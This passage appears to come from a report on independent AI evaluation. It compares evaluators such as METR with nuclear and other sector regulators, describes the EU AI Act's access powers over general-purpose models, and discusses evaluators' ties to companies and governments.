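The study also compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concludes that AI needs formal procedures for access, for responding to findings, for fixing faults, and for checking that the fixes worked. Companies currently decide nearly all of these matters for themselves. By contrast, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at nuclear plants and can order an operator to make changes or shut a reactor down. METR can publish what it finds at Anthropic, except for anything Anthropic removes, but Anthropic doesn't have to act on the findings.

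The European Union has gone furthest towards giving regulators legal power to access AI models. Its AI Act lets the European Commission obtain access to general-purpose models to evaluate them. Draft rules from spring 2026 would have extended this access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the computers that run the model, and everything open to the company's own employees, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026), which supported the extension. An evaluator working for the Commission under such rules would not need an invitation from the company.

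Legal powers would not remove the ties, however. METR already has a contract to advise the European AI Office, and it receives money from the UK's AI Security Institute. Governments that want to inspect frontier models will have to hire from the same small group of experts, at least at first, and will also need rules about those hires' recent jobs, relatives and donors.
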